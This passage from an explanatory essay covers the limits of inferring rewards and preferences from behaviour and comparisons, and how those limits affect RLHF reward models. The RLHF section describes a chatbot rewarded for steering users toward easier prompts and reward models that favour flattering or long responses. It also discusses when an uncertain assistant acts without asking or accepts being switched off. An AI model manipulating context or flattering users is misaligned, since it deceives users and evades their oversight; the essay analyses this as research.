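In a noisy comparison, the driver considers two trips with total rewards G₁ and G₂ and picks the first with probability

exp(G₁/λ) / (exp(G₁/λ) + exp(G₂/λ))

Comparing two trips from O to D gives the same information as her route choices. Comparing trips from different starts reveals more, because the potentials at the two starts do not cancel.

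The last row does best because the stretches can start and end anywhere and have any length, including zero. With λ = 1, a driver would prefer driving O-A to not driving at all 27% of the time if the link costs 1, but 12% of the time if it costs 2, as it does in the version of the costs shifted at A. Her answers would therefore distinguish two sets of costs that no log of her commute could distinguish. A researcher can also use a hypothetical comparison to ask the cyclist about the ride to the upper library apart from the library itself, since her visits always combine the two.

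Skalse and colleagues warn that these results rely heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each pair many times. Someone who answered without error would reveal only which stretch is better, not by how much. In some environments, their answers would stay the same under any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zeros at zero. In the tunnel example, a jam could have a reward of −4 instead of −6 without changing the order of the outcomes, but the tunnel would then be a better choice than the road on average. Perfect answers can therefore be less useful than noisy ones. Choices between gambles would reveal the relative sizes of the rewards, but not their unit.

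Stated comparisons also require a model of how people answer, so an observer who moves from logs to surveys replaces one uncertain behavioural model with another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Daniel Kahneman's work on how people's stated preferences about an experience vary with when they are asked. A cyclist may answer differently just after climbing a hill than at breakfast.

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity than either alone if each resolves something the other doesn't. For example, the values of actions in each state rule out potential shaping but not S′-redistribution, while scores for whole trips rule out S′-redistribution but not all potential shaping. They add that most sources seem to leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, so collecting data from several environments may help more.

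### From what someone ranks higher to what she values

The fourth premise also has a serious defence. A driver usually knows her own life better than an official does, and an official who overrules her needs another standard, which may be only the official's own taste. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* argues that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. It attributes to Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson the weaker view that preferences are only evidence of welfare.

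An observer may not be able to infer a person's informed preferences from a log of her choices alone. The driver who hasn't heard about the tunnel repair avoids the tunnel, but she might prefer to use it if she knew, and her log doesn't show whether she would.

Sen's objection would remain even if everyone were fully informed. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes a passage from Sen's 1977 essay "Rational Fools", in which he wrote that a person "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between his interests, his welfare, what he thinks should be done, and what he does. Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe all four.

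Suppose a driver avoids a street beside a school because she thinks it is wrong to use it as a short cut. The detour takes three minutes that she would rather spend at home. A reward fitted to her driving log gives the street a low value, which correctly describes both her behaviour and what she thinks she should do. But it is misleading about her comfort and convenience, because the short cut would be better for both. A second driver may avoid the same street because children near the road make him anxious. The two logs can be identical, even though a fence along the pavement might relieve his anxiety without saving her any time.

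In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), Hausman, a philosopher of economics, mostly defends the way economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour, but he criticises them for defining preferences by choices and welfare by preferences. The uninformed tunnel driver illustrates the first mistake, since her choice depends on a false belief as much as on her preferences, and the driver who avoids the school street illustrates the second.

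A ranking also omits the reasons behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes preference models in general for this, and for mixing values indiscriminately with other signals. Without the reasons, an observer can mispredict what people will do when circumstances change. At weekends, when the school is empty, the first driver might take the short cut, but someone who avoids the street because of its speed bumps would not. The observer can add "school open" to the list of features, but has to think of it first.

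Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as safety or honesty, then weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. This describes the school street better than a single cost does, but the observer has to infer more hidden parts from the same choices, which makes the identification problem worse unless there is other evidence. They acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little and suggest drawing on what language models have learned about evaluative words from human text. They also propose that general-purpose assistants should follow the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people affected, rather than maximise anyone's inferred preferences. This reduces the need for a complete reward, but someone still has to settle the standards.

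### Reward models for language models

Chatbot developers use human comparisons on a large scale in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that this practice substitutes preferences for values and treats them as homogeneous and static.

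*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard model, which is the rule for comparing two trips with λ = 1. The rewards are r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the scores for two responses to a prompt x. The prediction depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding any number c(x) to the score of every response to x leaves the prediction unchanged. The comparisons therefore leave one number undetermined for each prompt. The number c(x) resembles a potential attached to the start of a trip.

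When a chatbot answers each prompt separately, c(x) does no harm because it doesn't change which response is best. It matters once a system can influence which prompts it receives. Suppose two answers to a hard question score 2 and 1, two answers to an easy question score 5 and 4, and people prefer the first answer in each pair 73% of the time. Scores of 7 and 6 for the hard question would predict the same preferences. But a chatbot trained to maximize total reward over a conversation would be rewarded for steering the user towards the easy question under the first set of scores and towards the hard question under the second.

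Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as an incentive to manipulate the context, for example by persuading users to give instructions that are easier to satisfy. The ambiguity makes the problem worse, because the comparisons don't show which contexts deserve more reward. The network's design and training determine that instead, much as the starting values and penalties did in the Google Maps project. Anyone who uses the scores to judge which of two conversations went better faces the same difficulty. Comparing responses across prompts would give some information, but people may find it hard to say whether a good proof is better than a good poem.

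Other errors arise within a single prompt. Yang and colleagues discuss reward models that score long or flattering responses higher. If the better responses in the training data also tend to be longer, a reward for quality and a reward for length fit the data almost equally well, just as distance and time do when all roads have the same speed. The ambiguity causes trouble in training, when the chatbot starts to produce long responses that are not good.

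Their method splits the network's internal description of a response into two parts and lets the score depend on only one of them. A second predictor uses the other part to predict people's preferences, while training removes whatever makes those predictions succeed. In tests on mathematics and open-ended dialogue, Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better chatbots after training, and less sensitivity to length and flattery. These improvements are useful, but if the people who compare responses favour flattery, then flattery predicts their answers, and nothing in the comparisons shows that it shouldn't count. Calling it irrelevant is a judgement about what people ought to reward, which brings back the fourth premise.

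The wording of the question also limits the result. People usually judge how well a response follows an instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish this from judging whether the response is good for the user overall. A clear, accurate answer about how to gamble online may deserve a high score for following the instruction but a low one for being good for the user.

### Keeping every feasible reward

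If several rewards fit, a machine could keep the whole feasible set and take its uncertainty into account, which is close to what Russell proposed. The usual way to do this is to give each reward a probability and update by Bayes' rule. However, the log is equally probable under every feasible reward, so updating never changes their relative odds. The designers' initial assumptions about a cyclist's taste for altitude would therefore remain unchanged even after the machine had seen a million of her trips.

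One response to this uncertainty is to ask the person what she wants. Suppose a scheduling assistant could move a cyclist's weekly meeting from the lower library to the upper one. Under some of the rewards that fit her log, the move is worth 3 to her, and under the others it is worth −5. The assistant gives the first group a probability of 70%. Moving the meeting without asking has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. Asking first, and moving it only if she agrees, has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so asking is worthwhile if the question itself lowers her reward by less than 1.5. By the same calculation, an uncertain machine has a reason to let people overrule it or switch it off, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such uncertainty may prevent some dangerous incentives.

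The benefit of asking depends on the assistant's probabilities, though. If it were 99% sure that the move helps, asking would add only 0.05, and it would act without checking whenever the penalty for asking was larger than that. It would do the same if it were confident for bad reasons. Her answers may also be wrong. If each is wrong with probability ε, the value of asking falls to 2.1 − 3.6ε, and with a penalty of 1, asking is worthwhile only when ε is below about 14%. The assistant also has to ask about something on which the feasible rewards differ. It would learn nothing about the move by asking which street she prefers on the way to the upper library.

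A more cautious machine could act only when the action is an improvement under every feasible reward. This works well for choosing a route between fixed endpoints, because the potentials don't affect that choice. But a machine choosing a destination may never act. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so any change is worse than the status quo under some feasible reward and better under another. The rule treats inaction as safe, which may harm a person stuck with a bad arrangement.

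Under this rule, the machine ranks some pairs of outcomes and not others, so its own preferences are incomplete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue for something similar on different grounds. They suggest that a system should fully rank outcomes within a given sequence of contexts but leave outcomes from different sequences unranked against each other, so that it has no reason to move people from one context to another. For a chatbot, that would make the free number c(x) harmless again. They say it is still unclear how to build such systems at scale.

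The feasible rewards can all agree and still be wrong if the true objective isn't among them. In the capped-toll example, every additive reward that fits the link shares assigns a toll road a lower cost than a free one, although the toll road on its own costs more. A machine that kept the whole additive set would find no disagreement about which road costs less, and would act as if the wrong ranking were certain.

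Finally, a machine could look for situations in which the feasible rewards predict different behaviour. To find out why riders avoid the upper library, a hire company could offer electric bikes on randomly chosen days. If the motor makes slopes irrelevant and the cyclist then visits both libraries equally often, the climb was the reason. If she still goes to the lower library, she probably prefers it for itself. The company would learn more from this experiment than from years of ordinary logs.

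It also relies on the second premise, that the experiment doesn't change her preferences. During a few weeks of effortless trips, she may make friends at the upper library, which would give her a reason to keep going there. Riders might object to being experimented on, or choose differently because they know the company is watching. The most informative situations are often ones nobody should create. Closing the road to a hospital would show how much people will give up to reach it, but a council can't justify closing the road just to learn this.
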